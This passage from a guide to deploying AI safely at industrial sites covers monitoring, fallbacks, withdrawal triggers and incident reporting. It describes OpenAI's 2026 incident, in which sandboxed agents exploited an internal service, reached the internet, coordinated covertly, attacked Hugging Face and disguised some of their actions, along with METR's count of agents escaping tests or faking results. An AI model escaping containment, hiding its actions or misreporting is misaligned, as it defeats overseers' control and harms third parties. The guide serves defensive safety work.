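| Environment | Whether temperature, pressure and wind are within the operating limits | Some limits, such as "good lighting", are hard to check automatically |
| Health | How uncertain the model is about its forecast | It usually depends on the model it is supposed to check |
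| Behaviour | Whether each command is within safe bounds | Tight bounds remove much of the benefit of AI |

Researchers are working on software that detects when an input is unlike the training data, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on it. Controlling the environment can be easier. If a vision model works badly in poor light, for example, the site can install lamps and a light meter. Adelard also warns against treating a model's confidence score as a probability, because a forecast marked "99% confident" may be wrong far more often than once in 100.

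The site has to monitor the plant as well as the AI system. If the AI has ordered the vent valve shut and the pressure keeps falling, the valve may be stuck open, even though every command was correct. CISA and the other agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. An operator may hear escaping gas that no instrument has picked up.

Too many false alarms can make a monitor useless. Suppose the system makes a forecast every minute, and the monitor wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of its forecasts. That is about 14 false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once a month, operators will see about 430 false alarms for each real one, and they will probably stop checking.

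### Safe states and stuck machines

An alarm is useful only if somebody has already decided how to respond to it. Adelard doubts that conventional equipment can usually take over an AI system's task, because the site would have used that equipment in the first place, and expects a person to take over. A conventional fallback of the kind CISA and the other agencies recommend can still work if it does a simpler job. At the tank, a fixed rule could open the vent slightly at 9.5 bar whenever the interlock detects nobody nearby. This would keep the tank safe, although it would waste gas and would not account for the wind.

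Switching off the AI system does not always lead to a safe state. For example, pressure in a warm tank keeps rising while the vent valve is shut. The fallback plan therefore has to include the steps the operator should take before the relief valve opens. The agencies also want existing emergency procedures to cover how to bypass or replace a failed AI system.

Unlike the software at the tank, the inspection robot needs a retrieval plan, because it can break down in the contaminated room and block a doorway. The plan protects the people who would otherwise improvise a rescue. It should name the rescuers, limit their dose and specify when they should leave the robot there. The site should rehearse the plan in a clean room with the robot's power off, because a robot that is easy to push when it is on may lock its joints when its battery dies.

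### Why containment needs testing

A site can install all these safeguards and still be wrong about whether they work. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had left out some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could install software only through an internal service, but that service had internet access.

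OpenAI had tested the sandbox and wrongly assumed that it would hold and that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the internal service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which led to a break-in between 11 and 13 July.

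Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. In late May, a team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The service crashed on 4 July, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They fixed the flaws they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

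The repairs dealt with particular flaws, but the leaders of the response did not yet understand how the agents were working together. OpenAI also had software that checked its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

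#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now says nobody should assume that any single control is fully robust. It is adding separate network barriers around the sandbox and around the computers that host it, and making them harder for agents to alter. It is also developing tools that use its own models to attack the barriers regularly, because an apparently unrelated change can open a gap in a system that was secure a month earlier.

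OpenAI's claims about its new containment still need independent testing. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI, but they concentrated on the week of the attack and did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and they say these agents are often unreliable.

The breach is weak evidence of how often an AI system would escape at an industrial site. A narrow model that forecasts pressure won't plan a break-in, and OpenAI's agents were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. The breach is more relevant to language-model agents, and to anyone who relies on a barrier that no one has seriously tried to cross. The site with the gas tank could give skilled testers the AI system's login and ask them to reach the interlock or another valve. The site should also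 send forbidden commands, unplug sensors and time how long staff take to stop the system. It should repeat these tests whenever the network changes.

The record of the AI system's actions also needs protection. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. A site can guard against this by recording commands at the valve itself, where the AI system can't edit the record.

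Impossible tasks also contributed to the breach. OpenAI's test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise a broken task and stop. For the same reason, a robot whose route is blocked should be able to report a surface as "not inspected" without the site counting that as a failure.

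### Triggers for withdrawal

CISA and the other agencies advise plants to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. The site should write these down before the AI system starts work, as it does with the pass marks for a trial. At the tank, the AI system might lose its role if

- gas reaches anyone, even if they are unhurt;
- the interlock fails a test;
- the interlock blocks four wrong releases within a batch of 100 demands;
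- conditions move outside the operating limits; or
- no one on shift can take over.

The third trigger, four or more errors in a batch of 100 demands, is based on the claimed error rate of 1 in 100. A system that meets this claim would reach the trigger in only about 2% of batches. At two demands a day, a batch takes 50 days, so chance alone would cause a needless withdrawal about once in seven years. A trigger of two errors would be too sensitive, because the same system would reach it in about a quarter of batches.

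Each blocked release is a dangerous error that only the interlock stopped. Staff may see it as proof that the safeguards work, which is partly right, but a rising count is also the site's best early evidence that the AI system is getting worse.

Stopping should require much less evidence than restarting. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule, the doubts on 27 June would probably have led staff to stop the test, if they had rated the alert as severe. Half an hour is far too long at the tank, where a fire can bring the pressure to the relief valve's limit in two minutes, so the stop there has to be automatic.

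### Updates and new sites

Approval should lapse when the model or the site changes. Engineers can usually show which parts of ordinary software a correction affects, but Adelard warns that retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the new data. It says engineers should expect an update to introduce some errors as well as remove others. For example, an update that improves forecasts in hot weather might make them worse in fog.

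A site therefore has to repeat far more tests than those covering the part the supplier meant to improve, and review the list of hazards if new kinds of error appear. Before buying the system, the site should work out how long retesting will take. If a full retest takes six weeks and the supplier updates the model every month, the site will never finish approving a version before the next one arrives. The contract should let the site delay updates and, as CISA and the other agencies recommend, switch off AI features itself.

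A second tank needs its own approval, and the first tank can change after it has been approved. For example, a sensor may lose accuracy too slowly to set off an alarm. If each approval expires, perhaps after a year, the site has to check for such changes.

### Waymo's recall and OpenAI's pauses

In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove around stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, according to The Washington Times (2025). Waymo corrected the software but kept the taxis in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a change under which the cars would no longer prioritize getting out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing.

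Another incident on 1 December showed that the problem remained, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The Austin school district also said that Waymo had refused to stop operating near schools. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) then reported that the company would file a voluntary recall. The recall took no cars off the road, because all 3,067 had received the new software by 17 November (Claims Journal, 2025).

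| | Waymo | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Regulator opens an inquiry, 17 October 2025 | Team notices forbidden internet access, late May 2026 |
| First repair | Software update, 5–17 November | Flaws in the internal service fixed, 5–6 July |
| Sign that it had failed | Another incident, 1 December | Agents back on the internet, 8 July |
| Next response | Recall filed, 10 December, with cars still in service | Tests halted from 20 July, followed by a pause in some training |
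| Latest outcome in these accounts | More incidents, 12 and 14 January 2026 | Largest planned training run still on hold, 26 August |

The NTSB is investigating the January incidents. By then the school district had counted 24 violations, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Violations after 17 November show that the update had not solved the problem, though the count isn't a rate and doesn't show whether human drivers do better.

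Waymo had a good argument against withdrawing its cars altogether. They have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so replacing them with human drivers could have led to more injuries. But the company could have narrowed the role by keeping cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day until it had confirmed through testing that the repair worked. It would have lost some trips but kept most of the safety benefit.

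On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model that was mainly responsible. It later paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI describes the cost and delay as significant. The pause gave it time to strengthen its defences, but this doesn't show that the defences work. OpenAI also decided for itself when each activity could resume.

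OpenAI's decision was also easier in that no customer relied on the unreleased model, whereas people were using Waymo's taxis every day. A role becomes harder to withdraw once others depend on it, which is a reason to agree on the triggers for withdrawal while the system is still on trial.

### Reporting incidents

In both cases, outsiders noticed problems that the company had missed or thought it had solved. The school district kept counting violations after Waymo's update. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert led to an investigation. A site should therefore let neighbours, contractors and other companies report problems directly to someone outside the AI project.

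The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Sites that use the same model have a particular reason to share reports, because a common-cause failure at one site may soon happen at the others. The reports should include errors that an interlock blocked, because reporting only injuries would leave out most of the evidence.

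### Keeping manual skills and accepting the remaining risk

A site can withdraw an AI system only if people can still do its work. Switching the system off for one shift a week gives operators the regular practice they need and gives the site a current measure of human performance to compare with the system's. If managers consider even one shift without the system too dangerous, the site no longer has a fallback.

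No combination of safeguards removes all the risk. CISA and the other agencies write that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety, so the manager named as accountable for the AI system should accept the remaining risk in writing. For the tank, the document could state that gas may reach somebody about once in 137 years, and that this figure depends on the two detectors failing independently. It should also list the triggers and the expiry date.

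Any operator should be able to stop the system without the manager's permission. Restarting it should require the manager's approval, after someone outside the project has examined the evidence. OpenAI is making a similar change to its incident plan by clarifying who may pause an activity and who may approve resuming it. When the manager changes jobs, the approval should lapse until a successor has read and signed the document.
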